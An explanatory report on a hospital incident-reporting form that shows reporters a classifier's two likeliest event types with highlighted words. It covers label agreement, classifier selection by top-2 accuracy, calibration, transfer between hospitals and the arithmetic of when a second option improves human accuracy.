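# Showing incident reporters and safety analysts a classifier's two likeliest categories, with explanations

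## What the interface does and who uses it

An incident report is a written account of an event that harmed someone or could have, filed with the organisation where it happened. Hospitals in many countries collect these reports through an electronic system, and some countries, including Canada, Japan, England and Norway, require hospitals to have one. The staff member who writes the report (the reporter) also assigns it a category, called the event type, such as "fall", "medication related" or "laboratory test". A safety specialist (the analyst) later reviews the report and may change the event type.

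A classifier is a program that has learned from past reports which wording tends to go with which event type, and it can propose an event type for a new report. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, designed an interface that builds a classifier into the reporting form. It shows the reporter the classifier's two likeliest event types and the words that influenced the prediction, and the reporter chooses the event type. Anyone who builds or buys such an interface needs to know whether people choose better with it than without it, and how to notice when they merely follow the classifier's suggestions.

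### How a report travels through a hospital

A report has structured fields for the event type, level of harm, date and location, and a free-text narrative that describes what happened and what became of the patient. Staff report near misses and unsafe conditions as well as injuries.

Reporters are mostly nurses, doctors and technicians, for whom reporting is a small part of the job. Once they submit a report, it goes to hospital staff such as risk managers, analysts, nurse managers, physicians or biomedical engineers. According to *Automating Patient Safety Event Report Classification using Natural Language Processing* (Islam, 2024), a master's thesis from the University of Toronto, analysts often have to go through all of a day's reports by hand, confirm or correct each event type and severity level, and pick out the events that deserve a closer look.

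Few reports get that deeper look. Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, studied a large Canadian health system whose staff filed 101,239 reports between January 2017 and March 2025, or about 34 a day. Safety specialists screened the reports and passed on those that might be severe. A committee of clinicians, specialists and managers then reviewed 2,675 of them, under 3% of the total. Reporters' own severity ratings were a weak guide to which reports needed this review. When the researchers sorted a test sample of about 20,000 reports by those ratings, the first 200 held only 21% of the events the committee had judged highly severe. When a trained model ranked the reports, the first 200 held 77%. This result concerns severity, not event type, but it shows how much can depend on the review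 that follows a reporter's first label.

The reporter and analyst roles overlap in practice. *Patient safety incident reporting software* (Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 730 users of reporting software in two Finnish regions in early 2024. Of these, 512 only wrote reports, 143 both wrote and handled them, and 75 handled them or used the software in some other way. In Finland, the unit's manager often handles the reports. An interface for reporters will therefore also reach people who review other people's reports, and some hospitals have no separate team of specialists supporting those reviewers.

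### Why the event type matters

The event type helps decide who reads the report. A report of a broken infusion pump is most useful to someone who can take the pump out of service, and it may reach that person later if the reporter files it as a drug error. Among the Finnish respondents who handled reports or used the software in other ways, 31.5% agreed that reports always go automatically to the correct person, and 47% disagreed. These are opinions, and a wrong event type is only one possible cause of a misdirected report. The respondents were also a small, self-selected fraction of the 27,700 employees whom Koskiniemi and colleagues hoped to reach.

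Analysts also use event types to compare how many falls, laboratory errors or equipment failures occurred from one period to the next, and the hospital directs its preventive work accordingly. If a third of the pump failures are filed under "medication related", the equipment count is too low, the medication count is too high, and analysts miss a run of faulty pumps. Chen and colleagues add that somebody has to reread and reclassify the misplaced reports before the counts are useful.

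Choosing the right event type at the start is hard, largely because of the lists reporters choose from. A reporting system may offer more than 20 event types, and the hospital whose data Chen and colleagues used had 25. Reporters do not always have access to the definitions, and earlier studies found that their choice varies with their profession and with how they understand the event and the list. Islam adds that front-line staff are often not experts in the classification. In the Finnish survey, only 45.6% of users found the ready-made answers on the form comprehensive enough, and about 45% had received no training in the software.

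Reporters can avoid a difficult choice by picking a vague category. Chen and colleagues, citing a 2011 study by Gong, say that 25% of reports have labels such as "miscellaneous" or "other". Because the figure is old and hospitals differ, it is better treated as a sign of the problem than as an estimate for any particular hospital today. Although the label "other" is not exactly wrong, an analyst has to reread the report before it can add to any useful count.

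There are so many reports that rereading them takes a lot of time. England's national system received about 2.3 million between April 2021 and March 2022. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January to March 2025)* records that this system closed on 30 June 2024. Learn from Patient Safety Events replaced it. The newer counts appear in NHS England's *Quarter 2 2025/26 (July, August, September 2025)*, *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* (2026) and *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026). Staff recorded 809,103, 829,985 and 804,069 patient safety incidents in those quarters, or about 2.44 million in nine months. NHS England says better recording probably explains the rise and warns against reading it as a sign of more dangerous care. Of the incidents with a harm grade in the latest quarter, 94% involved low or no physical harm. Such incidents seldom justify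 individual investigations, and much of what analysts can learn from them comes from the counts.

The English data are harder to use for training or testing a classifier because the new national form does not capture detailed incident types as the old one did. It has a field for "involved agents", such as medications, devices or IT systems. This field sorts records for NHS England's partner bodies and triggers follow-up questions, but most reporters answer "none of the above". More detailed incident types would have to come from hospitals' local systems or from the narratives.

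### What the classifier computes

This kind of classifier takes the narrative as input and returns a probability for each of its event types. The probabilities add up to 100%. The program then ranks the event types by probability, and the top two are the first and second options.

One of the cases that Chen and colleagues present can serve as an example. The words that weighed most with their classifier were "pitocin" (a drug that brings on labour), "pump", "available" and "use", and the classifier assigned the report to "medication related". The correct event type was "equipment or devices". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probabilities for such a report were as follows:

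| Event type | Probability |
|---|---|
| Medication related | 46% |
| Equipment or devices | 31% |
| Care coordination or communication | 11% |
| Supplies | 5% |
| Omission or errors in assessment, diagnosis and monitoring | 4% |
| Maternal | 2% |
| Laboratory test | 1% |

The interface shows the two most likely event types because the second is sometimes right when the first is wrong, and a reporter who was present at the incident should be able to recognise the right one. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the right event type was the first option for about 75% of reports and among the first two for about 85%.

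Chen and colleagues' classifier can predict only the seven event types in the table, because they trained it on the most frequent types and left out the other 18, which accounted for 27% of the hospital's reports. The probabilities for the seven types still add up to 100%. A report of a patient's fall would therefore produce two options with percentages beside them, and both would be wrong, because "fall" is not among the seven. Each percentage shows how likely an event type is relative to the other six, and doesn't indicate whether the right type is missing from the list.

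### Following and rejecting suggestions

Four terms describe what can happen when a person works with suggestions like these.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion. In the pump example, a reporter over-relies by choosing "medication related" because it is listed first with 46% beside it.

Under-reliance means rejecting a correct suggestion. Chen and colleagues describe another report, about incorrect doses, which the classifier sensibly assigned to "medication related" because of the words "ketorolac", "ibuprofen" and "doses". A reporter who distrusts the classifier and files the report under "care coordination or communication" instead under-relies on it.

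Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, or to stop looking once a suggestion appears. A nurse who used to read the whole list of event types and now reads only the two suggested options shows this bias, even when one of them is right. One can count over-reliance report by report if one knows the right answers. Automation bias is one explanation for it, but haste or a poor grasp of the event types may produce the same count. The effect of automation bias on trained people can be large. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on the safety of AI in healthcare, cites a 2023 randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly protect the clinicians.

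Complementarity means that a person and a classifier together do better than either alone. Suppose that reporters working alone choose the right event type for 80 reports in 100, and that the classifier's first option is right for 75. There is complementarity if reporters using the interface get 86 right, but not if they get 78 right, which is better than the classifier's score but worse than the reporters' score without it. Complementarity is possible only if reporters and the classifier tend to make mistakes on different reports, or if reporters recognise a right answer on the screen that they would not have thought of themselves.

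Showing two options makes over-reliance slightly harder to count. If the second option is the right event type, choosing the first is over-reliance, and the design is meant to help the reporter choose the second. If neither option is right, choosing either is over-reliance, and the only good response is to look elsewhere in the list.

### The design, screen by screen

The reporter first enters the date, time and unit of the event, along with information about the patient and the reporter. They then enter the contributing factors and the level of harm before writing the narrative. Because the classifier produces its suggestions only after these answers are entered, the suggestions cannot influence them unless the reporter goes back to change them.

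The reporter then presses a button marked "classify". The two likeliest event types appear at the lower left of the screen with their probabilities. At the same time, the words of the narrative that contributed most to the prediction turn green in the upper part of the screen. A method named LIME selects these words by deleting words and measuring how the prediction changes. Chen and colleagues describe the green as marking the influential words for "the predicted event type", in the singular. They do not explain how a reporter who is hesitating between the two options, and would want to know which words support the second, could tell.

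The reporter selects the event type that fits best from a drop-down menu at the lower right. The report's event type field stays empty until the reporter makes this selection, so the first option is not entered by default. Chen and colleagues do not specify whether the menu holds the hospital's full list of event types. It would need to, since otherwise a reporter shown two wrong options could not select the correct type.

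Finally, the interface asks whether the reporter agrees with the classifier's prediction, and the hospital can use the answers to refine the classifier later. The wording is somewhat ambiguous when the screen shows two predictions, since a reporter who chose the second could reasonably answer yes or no.

The design has no separate screen for analysts. Chen and colleagues expect the same highlighted words to help analysts see why a report has its event type, and they expect a short list of candidates to make reclassification faster. But the analyst's review is currently a second opinion on the reporter's choice. If both people see the same two options and the same green words, the analyst is more likely to accept a wrong suggestion that the reporter accepted.

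### Aims and status

Chen and colleagues' first stated aim is to give reporters less to memorise. Twenty or more event types are hard to remember, and two options with reasons should take less mental effort than the full list. They also want a person to keep making the decision, with the program only assisting. They call this level 2 automation and suggest that it may reduce the risks of over-reliance. The highlighted words are meant to show the classifier's reasoning and so build trust in its recommendations.

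These aims conflict to some extent. A reporter who no longer needs to know the list of event types is also less able to see that both options are wrong. Having a person make the choice guards against error only if that person has information the classifier lacks. Reporters often do, since they know what happened on the ward, but they may not know how the hospital classifies it. Greater trust in the classifier also helps only on the reports where it is right.

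The interface is a mock-up that Chen and colleagues drew in Figma, a tool for designing screens, and their paper reports no trial with reporters or analysts. They acknowledge this and say future research should examine effects such as automation bias and measure mental workload and the accuracy of people's decisions. They also announce a usability study with health professionals.

The group had no known user test of the two-option interface as of early December 2026. The journal *JMIR Human Factors* lists the works that cite *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, and four of the 28 journal articles on the list have Hongbo Chen as first author. They cover disease detection in chest X-rays, computer systems that look for surgical items left inside patients, stigmatising language in health records, and the severity ranking of incident reports.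 The ranking paper is the closest, but it measures how well models order reports and does not return to the two-option interface. Islam's thesis, from the same Toronto circle, covers severity ranking and ways to reduce the work of labelling reports. A user test could still exist outside this list, for example in a thesis or a conference talk.

Putri, Rachmawaty and Jafar (2026) went further in building a system, and describe a working web application from Indonesia in *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)*. A nurse dictates or types the account, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, tidies the narrative and recommends an incident category, which the nurse reviews and confirms. A head nurse can then revise or reject the report, and quality and safety staff make the final check. Six experts judged the system's relevance and 17 prospective users judged its clarity,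 and both groups were almost unanimous in its favour. Nobody measured whether nurses chose the right category more often with the recommendation than without. Putri and colleagues state that their results do not establish reliability, usability in real work or clinical effectiveness, and they plan to test usability next.

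## Checking the labels and choosing the classifier

A classifier learns from the event types that reporters and analysts chose for past reports. If two nurses file the same kind of pump failure under different event types, the classifier learns from both labels. Its developers then score it against similar labels, so some correct predictions count as errors, and some wrong predictions count as correct because the label contains the same mistake. Anyone building the two-option interface should therefore check how good the labels are before comparing classifiers.

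Errors in a hospital's recorded event types can make a classifier look much less accurate than it is. Suppose the recorded types are right for 90% of reports, the classifier is right for 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The classifier will match the recorded type for only about 77% of reports (0.85 × 0.90, plus a little for reports on which both are wrong in the same way).

### How well people agree

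A plain percentage of agreement is hard to interpret, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled the same ratings among the reports:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than randomly shuffled ratings would give. On an ordered scale such as severity, a large difference between two ratings lowers alpha more than a small one. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is an alpha of at least 0.8, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

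Suppose two analysts label 100 reports and differ on 20. If they use seven event types in the proportions that Chen and colleagues found in their 2024 data, shuffled labels would differ on about 82 reports, so alpha is 1 − 20/82, or 0.76. If they instead use only two event types, and one accounts for 90% of the labels, shuffled labels would differ on only 18 reports, so alpha is 1 − 20/18, or −0.11. The analysts still agree on 80 reports, but they gave all 80 the more common label.

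Even colleagues can disagree widely about severity. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites an alpha of 0.376 among 28 staff of a radiotherapy department, meaning they disagreed 62% as much as they would have if their ratings had been shuffled. The figure comes from *Interrater reliability of a near-miss risk index for incident learning systems* (Mullen, Nyflot and colleagues, 2016). The staff scored reports from 0 to 4, and the researchers had first edited the reports for clarity, so bad writing explains little of the disagreement. Missing facts can explain some of it. Beidler and colleagues give the example of a report about a wrong headrest at one radiotherapy session. If the report omits the part of the body and the total number of sessions, a reader cannot tell whether to score it 2 or 3, and their classifier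 counts scores of 3 and above as high severity.

People agree better on the type of event. In *Veracity of Data Elements in Radiation Oncology Incident Learning Systems* (2016), Kapur, Evans and colleagues had 48 volunteers from 21 institutions enter the same small set of incidents into a test version of a national radiotherapy system. Kappa, which like alpha is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.781 for the event classification and 0.326 for the likelihood of harm. Trainees agreed least. In *Inter-Rater Variability in Classification of Incidents in a New Incident Reporting System* (2015), three physics students labelled 33 cases on a form modelled on the same system. Their kappa was 0.946 for event type but 0.139 for the severity of the dose error.

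These figures are probably too favourable for a hospital-wide reporting form. The radiotherapy system has a short list of event types, such as "near miss" and "operational/process improvement", and choosing among them is easier than choosing among 25. *Transformer Models Enhance Explainable Risk Categorization of Incidents Compared to TF-IDF Baselines* (2025) found somewhat less agreement at the University Hospital of Würzburg, where the categories were longer-standing. A second risk manager there relabelled 617 incident reports using a list of only four categories, and kappa was 0.75. Clear categories seem to matter outside health care too. *The effectiveness of safety observation classification* checked 1,988 safety observations at a scaffolding company and found that staff generally classified them correctly when the category was easy to understand.

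Chen and colleagues give no agreement figure for the event-type labels used with the classifier behind the two-option interface. Each report came with the single event type recorded in the hospital's system, and they describe no second labelling. The only agreement they measured, a kappa of 0.83, was between two graduate students judging whether highlighted words were relevant to the prediction.

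The group's 2026 severity study suggests how much reporters and later reviewers disagree. Chen and colleagues also compared their model with reporters' ratings using only the reports that the hospital's committee had reviewed. In the test sample, the 200 reports ranked highest by the model included 83% of the high-severity events, while the 200 ranked highest by reporters' ratings included 41%. The sample had about 535 reports, so 200 picked at random would have included about 37%, only slightly less than with the reporters' ratings. The reporters' ratings look so weak partly because the specialists' screening had already removed most of the easy cases.

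A severity model trained on reporters' ratings would learn from these weak labels. The committee's labels are better, but they exist only for reports that specialists chose to forward. In their analysis of all 101,239 reports, Chen and colleagues counted the rest as not severe. They warn that some severe events may be among them, and that the model may partly reproduce the specialists' screening habits. They propose that experts review a sample of the reports that specialists did not forward.

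### Labelling a sample twice

A hospital can check its event types in a similar way. It should draw a random sample of recent reports from all wards, including "other" and the rare event types. With 300 reports, an agreement rate of 80% is accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points. A random sample of that size will contain very few reports of the rarest types, so the team should draw extra reports of those types and leave them out of the overall agreement rate.

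Two analysts then label every report independently, using the same written definitions. They should not see each other's answers, the reporter's choice or a classifier's suggestion, since seeing a suggestion tends to bias labels towards it. Each analyst should be able to note a second event type when two are defensible, which helps in judging an interface that offers two options, and to mark a narrative that has too little detail to classify. In the exercise with the three physics students, all three gave different answers more often on the collection with shorter narratives (23% of the time, against 16%).

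Once both analysts have finished, the team calculates alpha and tabulates which event types the analysts confused with each other. The analysts discuss each disagreement, and a third person decides any they cannot settle. The team should keep the original labels too, because the settled ones don't show which reports were hard. If most disagreements involve the same two event types, the definitions probably need rewriting, and the team can then test the new wording on a fresh batch of reports.

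Comparing the settled labels with the event types in the archive then shows roughly how often the archive is wrong, and for which types. If it is mostly right, the team can train a classifier on the archive and save the doubly labelled reports for testing. If it is not, adding more reports with the same kind of labels won't help much, as a Swedish project found. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) had 75,000 reports from the region of Västmanland, classified by more than 500 people. When they gave the model examples with these labels, its answers matched the manual classifications only about half the time, which they attribute to inconsistent labelling. Pharmacists had reclassified 2,434 of the reports, discussing their differences until they agreed, and the researchers used these reports to develop their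 later instructions for the model.

### Word counts and context

Before a conventional classifier can process a narrative, a program has to turn the text into numbers. The older way is to count words. In the common version called TF-IDF, a word weighs more if it is frequent in the report and rare elsewhere:

weight = count in this report × log(number of reports ÷ number of reports containing the word)

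In an archive of 500 reports, a word like "patient" that appears in 450 of them gets a weight of 0.11 each time it occurs, while a word like "pitocin" that appears in 10 gets 3.9. The method works well when a few distinctive words are enough to identify the event type, but it ignores word order. It represents "The pump failed after the nurse gave the dose" and "the nurse gave the dose after the pump failed" identically.

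Contextual representations come from a transformer, the kind of neural network used in current language models. It turns each word into a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. For example, "pump" gets different numbers in a sentence about breastfeeding than in one about an infusion. In their 2024 study, Chen and colleagues took these numbers from RoBERTa-base, a transformer already trained on a large body of general text, and trained several conventional classifiers on them. A support vector machine was the most accurate. It learns a boundary between each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven event types and predicts the type that wins the most pairs.

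The data were 861 reports filed in 2019 and 2020 from the maternity units of one hospital in the southeastern United States. Of these, 627 fell into the classifier's seven event types, and 126 of those formed the test set. Always choosing the most common type would have been right for 29.4% of the test reports. The best classifier using word counts, a logistic regression, was right for 66.7% (84 reports), and the support vector machine was right for 75.4% (95 reports).

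The difference is 11 reports. Chance could explain it if there were more than about 30 reports that only one of the two classifiers got right, but Chen and colleagues do not give that number. A larger comparison gives stronger evidence that context helps, though it concerns severity. On all 101,239 Canadian reports, the best classifier using word counts had an average precision of 0.49 (1 would mean that every severe event ranked above every other report). Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters that Chen and colleagues trained further on the hospital's reports, reached 0.70 as a classifier and 0.89 when they trained it to rank.

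### What the overall accuracy hides

Accuracy for all event types together can hide a type on which the classifier is nearly useless. The usual score for a single type is F1, which combines precision (of the reports assigned to the type, how many belong there) and recall (of the reports that belong there, how many the classifier found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For "laboratory test", the 2024 classifier had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.920, which gives 0.958. The published recall figures also make it possible to work out the number of test reports behind each score:

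| Event type | Test reports | Classified correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 25 | 23 | 0.958 |
| Care coordination or communication | 37 | 31 | 0.775 |
| Maternal | 12 | 9 | 0.750 |
| Medication related | 18 | 13 | 0.743 |
| Supplies | 10 | 7 | 0.737 |
| Equipment or devices | 11 | 7 | 0.667 |
| Omission or errors in assessment, diagnosis and monitoring | 13 | 5 | 0.400 |

Most of these rows are based on so few reports that one more correct answer would raise the recall by 5 to 10 percentage points. The low score for omissions is harder to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues explain that the classifier often assigned omissions to "care coordination or communication", and that many reports fit both categories. In their example, staff fail to document that they have removed a patient's epidural catheter, and the pharmacy then withholds a drug the doctor ordered because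 it fears a complication. The first part is an omission and the second is a coordination problem, but the form accepts only one event type. A second labelling would show whether analysts also disagree about such reports. If they do, a better classifier cannot fix the problem, and the hospital needs clearer definitions or a form that accepts two event types.

The Würzburg study is a more extreme case. Word counts and a German transformer both reached an accuracy of 0.75, but 72% of the reports belonged to one category, "Organization", so always choosing it would have scored 0.72. The average F1 across the four categories, weighted equally, was 0.35 for word counts and 0.44 for the transformer. The transformer rarely identified reports about consent, of which there were only six. The results do not support the claim in the discussion of *Transformer Models Enhance Explainable Risk Categorization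 of Incidents Compared to TF-IDF Baselines* that the transformer identified the rare categories accurately.

The 2024 classifier's 75.4% accuracy for its first option applies only to its seven event types, which made up 72.8% of the maternity reports. Across all the reports, a reporter on the ward would find the first option right about 55% of the time (0.754 × 0.728) and one of the two options right about 62%.

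### Choosing on top-2 accuracy

An interface with two options needs a classifier that often has the right event type among its first two, and the most accurate classifier is not always the best at this. In the 2024 test, these were the results:

| Classifier | First option right | Right type among first two |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, contextual (RoBERTa-base) | 95 of 126 (75.4%) | 107 of 126 (84.9%) |
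| Logistic regression, word counts | 84 of 126 (66.7%) | 108 of 126 (85.7%) |
| Small neural network, contextual (a multilingual RoBERTa) | not the best of its group | 111 of 126 (88.1%) |

The word-count classifier's first option was correct for 11 fewer reports than the support vector machine's, but its first two options included the correct category for one more report. Chen and colleagues used the support vector machine in their analysis of explanations, which is reasonable if the first option matters most. Top-2 accuracy does not measure how much a second option helps people make decisions.

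The test is too small to show which of the three classifiers has the best top-2 accuracy. The 95% intervals are about 78% to 90% for the support vector machine, 79% to 91% for the logistic regression and 81% to 93% for the neural network. A team would need about 800 test reports to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of three percentage points between two classifiers, even if one succeeded where the other failed on only one report in ten. It would need more reports if such differences were more frequent.

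When a team tries many combinations and reports the one with the best test score, some of its lead is luck, so the lead will shrink on new reports. Teams usually guard against this by choosing a classifier on one set of labelled reports and measuring it once on another set that played no part in the choice. If several classifiers still score too similarly to separate, the team can decide on other grounds, such as how many event types each one covers.

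Scores from different hospitals can't replace such a test. Chen and colleagues list earlier classifiers with accuracies of 92% and 98%, but the 92% came from a dataset of about 70,000 reports, and the 98% concerned only two types of incident.

### Language models

A general-purpose language model can classify reports from written instructions, without training on the hospital's archive. Krifors and colleagues did this with o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They first used it to sort reports by whether they concerned a medication error.

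The model matched the manual classifications 67% of the time using only its own knowledge, and about 75% of the time when given explicit rules. The team then added experienced pharmacists' undocumented knowledge to the instructions. The match rate stayed the same, but in several of the remaining disagreements the model's answer arguably followed the guidelines better than the human label did. Finally, the team added a second prompt to critique each classification. Pharmacists reviewed the cases where the two prompts gave conflicting results, and the team used their comments to improve the instructions.

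For the final test, two pharmacists independently classified 200 new reports, and the model agreed with them on 192 (96.0%). When it also had to choose the stage of the error, such as prescription, dispensing or administration, it agreed on 153 (76.5%). The second figure is the better guide for an event-type interface because the first comes from a yes-or-no question.

The 96.0% may also overstate the model's accuracy in everyday use. Krifors and colleagues describe the 200 test reports as medication error reports, so the test probably included few reports of other incidents, such as falls and lost samples. Yet medication errors make up only 5% to 6% of the region's 13,000 or so reports a year. If the model wrongly flagged 4% of the other reports, it would produce about 490 false alarms a year, alongside some 700 real medication error reports.

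Classifiers score lower when the task is to find causes. Wang et al. (2026) tested how well four small open models sorted 1,338 contributing factors from 300 investigation reports into 12 categories. BERT, an early transformer that they trained further for the task, had the best F1, at 63.6%, followed by Phi-2 at 54.9%. BERT often labelled organisational factors as personal ones. A hospital that relied on such labels would blame individuals for problems in how it organises work. *Is LLM a reliable risk detector?* tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 573 reports about incidents with electronic records. The best model extracted more than half of the risk factors.

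All these models are older than those available in late 2026, which would probably do better on the same reports. A team can check this quickly by running a new model on its doubly labelled sample. Krifors and colleagues used only written instructions so that they could later switch to a newer model. Some hospitals have less choice of model because they cannot send reports to an outside service. For this reason, Chen and colleagues tested only open models on secure computers. The Swedish team used a secured cloud installation.

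For a hospital with only a few hundred well-labelled reports, a language model with written instructions looks like the best starting point. The instructions can define all 25 event types, including those too rare to train on, and the labelled reports can be kept for testing. A word-count classifier is still worth running alongside it, because it takes very little computing and did as well as the contextual classifier on the first two options in the 2024 test.

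### Moving to another hospital

A classifier that works in one hospital may fail in another. Beidler and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise high-severity reports, using 7,094 reports from their radiotherapy department in Washington state. They tested both on reports from SAFRON, an international collection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen high-severity report gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-severity one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

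| Classifier | Own department | SAFRON |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| BlueBERT, trained on own reports | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| BlueBERT, trained further on SAFRON reports | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The word-count classifier did no better than guessing on the SAFRON reports. BlueBERT, a transformer trained on medical text, did little better until the researchers trained it on roughly 340 of them, a modest number for a hospital to label.

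The definition of high severity changed along with the wording of the reports. The department's panel scored near misses from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted 3 and 4 as high severity. For SAFRON, they counted everything above "minor". The same report could therefore be high severity under one definition but not the other, and part of the fall is due to this difference. The same can happen with event types if one hospital files a late laboratory result under "laboratory test" and another files it under "care coordination or communication".

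Classifiers may transfer to new hospitals better for event types than for severity. *Assessing the transferability of BERT to patient safety* (2025) trained BERT on 2,860 reports from a state-wide Australian system to recognise ten incident types. Its F-scores were above 89% on every test set, including 6,000 reports from an independent hospital-level system. Gains over older neural networks were uneven for the medium and low severity levels, which are less clear-cut. The Australian result is closer to what the two-option interface needs than the radiotherapy one, and it suggests that a classifier trained elsewhere can work when the new hospital uses the event types the same way.

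Reports also change over the years within a hospital. When Chen and colleagues trained their severity model on the earliest 70% of reports and tested it on the latest 20%, average precision was 0.92, close to the results with a random split. AI Sweden's *Large language models to analyze healthcare incidents* (2026) describes a national project in which Västmanland has joined the much larger regions of Västra Götaland and Skåne. The project could show how well Västmanland's method works elsewhere. In the meantime, a hospital that adopts an existing classifier should test it on its own most recent reports, labelled twice.

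### Checking the percentages

A reporter who sees 90% beside an option will reasonably assume that the option is nearly always right. If a classifier is calibrated, options marked 90% are right 90% of the time. An accurate classifier is not necessarily calibrated. A support vector machine that counts wins between pairs of event types does not produce percentages until its developers add a step to convert its scores.

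To check calibration, a team takes labelled reports that played no part in training and notes the percentage beside the first option for each. It sorts the reports into bands by that percentage, then compares the average percentage in each band with the share of reports for which the option was right. The result is a reliability table. Here is one with invented numbers for 500 reports:

| Percentage shown | Reports | Average shown | First option right | Actual share right |
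|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 40 | 34% | 12 | 30% |
| 40–59% | 80 | 50% | 36 | 45% |
| 60–79% | 130 | 70% | 78 | 60% |
| 80–100% | 250 | 92% | 200 | 80% |

This classifier is overconfident, most of all in the top confidence band, where a reporter is least likely to question it. The screen shows an average of 92% in that band, but one option in five is wrong. Across all bands, the average gap between displayed confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of reports in each band, is 9.7 percentage points. This measure is often called the expected calibration error.

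A small sample makes the table unreliable. With 130 reports in a band, an actual share of 60% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Spreading the 126 reports of the 2024 test evenly over four bands would raise that to about 17 points. The sample should also include reports whose event type the classifier cannot predict. These count as wrong in every band, so leaving them out makes the percentages look better than they will be on the ward. The second option needs a separate table because the screen shows its percentage too.

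If the gaps are large, the team can correct the percentages without retraining the classifier. The simplest correction is to show the actual share for the band, so that everything in the top band reads 80%. Temperature scaling is a smoother correction that raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 100%. The team picks the value of T that makes the percentages best fit a set of labelled reports. With a T of 2, the 46% and 31% in the earlier broken-pump example become 30% and 25%. The order of the options never changes, so top-1 and top-2 accuracy stay the same. The team should check that the correction works on a second set of reports.

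Language models need an extra step because they normally answer with an event type and no probability. One solution is to give the model the same report several times and count the answers. Krifors and colleagues collected six classifications per report, half of them from the prompt that criticised the first answer. They propose trusting a 6–0 or 5–1 result and sending a 4–2 or 3–3 split to a person. They do not report how often the unanimous answers were right, so the share of matching answers measures consistency and is not yet a probability of being correct. In two of the eight errors the model had misunderstood a term, once taking the name of a sales catalogue for a drug. Repeating the question may not correct such a mistake, because the model can make it all six times.

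Labelled reports turn the counts into usable percentages. Suppose the model gives the same answer all six times for 280 labelled reports, and this answer is right for 238 of them. The screen should then show 85% for a unanimous answer instead of 100%. A unanimous answer also leaves the two-option interface with no second option to show.

The alternative is to ask the model for a percentage for every event type on the list, which always gives a second option. These percentages tend to be round numbers and are often too high, so they need the same check against labelled reports. If options the model rates at 90% are right 75% of the time, the screen should show 75%.

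## Calculating what a second option can add

Reporters who choose only between the two options on the screen cannot exceed the classifier's top-2 accuracy, which was 84.9% in the 2024 test. How close reporters come to that limit depends on what they do when the first option is right, when the second is right, and when both are wrong. A team can use a short calculation to find which of these matters most before recruiting anyone for a trial. The calculation below uses counts from Chen and colleagues, but the formula and the assumptions about reporters are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

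### The break-even point

In the test of 126 reports, the first option was right for 95, the second for 12 and neither for 19. Three shares describe how reporters respond:

- f is the share of right first options that they wrongly abandon.
- s is the share of right second options that they pick.
- r is the share of the remaining reports that they solve from the full list of event types.

The number of correct event types is then:

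correct = 95 × (1 − f) + 12 × s + 19 × r

Here are two invented groups of reporters beside a program that accepts every first option automatically:

| | f | s | r | Correct, of 126 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95 | 75.4% |
| Careful reporters | 5% | 60% | 20% | 101.25 | 80.4% |
| Hasty reporters | 10% | 50% | 10% | 93.4 | 74.1% |

The hasty reporters correct about eight of the classifier's mistakes but change nine or ten of its correct answers to wrong ones, so the hospital would have done better to accept the first option every time.

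Reporters beat automatic acceptance only if they repair more than they spoil:

f < (12s + 19r) ÷ 95

If reporters never use the full list, r is 0 and the condition becomes f < 12s ÷ 95. To meet it, reporters who pick every right second option must abandon less than 12.6% of the right first options, and those who pick half must abandon less than 6.3%. Because there are nearly eight times as many right first options as right second options, an increase of one percentage point in f cancels a gain of about eight points in s.

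These limits are rough because they rest on only 12 reports. The true share of reports for which the second option is right could plausibly be from 5.5% to 16%. If s is 60% and r is 0, the break-even value of f is then between about 4% and 13%.

Complementarity requires reporters using the classifier to do better than both automatic acceptance and unaided reporters. Chen and colleagues have no figure for unaided reporters, so they can't make the second comparison.

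### The second option's own share of the gain

The careful reporters would keep some of their gain if the screen showed only one option. For the 31 reports that the classifier got wrong, they would have to find the right event type in the full list, and at a success rate of 20% they would classify about six correctly. A second option raises their success rate from 20% to 60% on 12 of those reports, which adds 4.8 correct answers, or 3.8 percentage points. That gain disappears if the second option also leads them to reject another 5% of the correct first options.

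The same arithmetic helps in choosing a classifier. The word-count classifier had a slightly higher top-2 accuracy than the support vector machine, but 24 of its 108 right answers were second options. Careful reporters would reach 77.6% with it, compared with 80.4% with the support vector machine. The word-count classifier is the better choice only if reporters pick the right second option at least 89% of the time.

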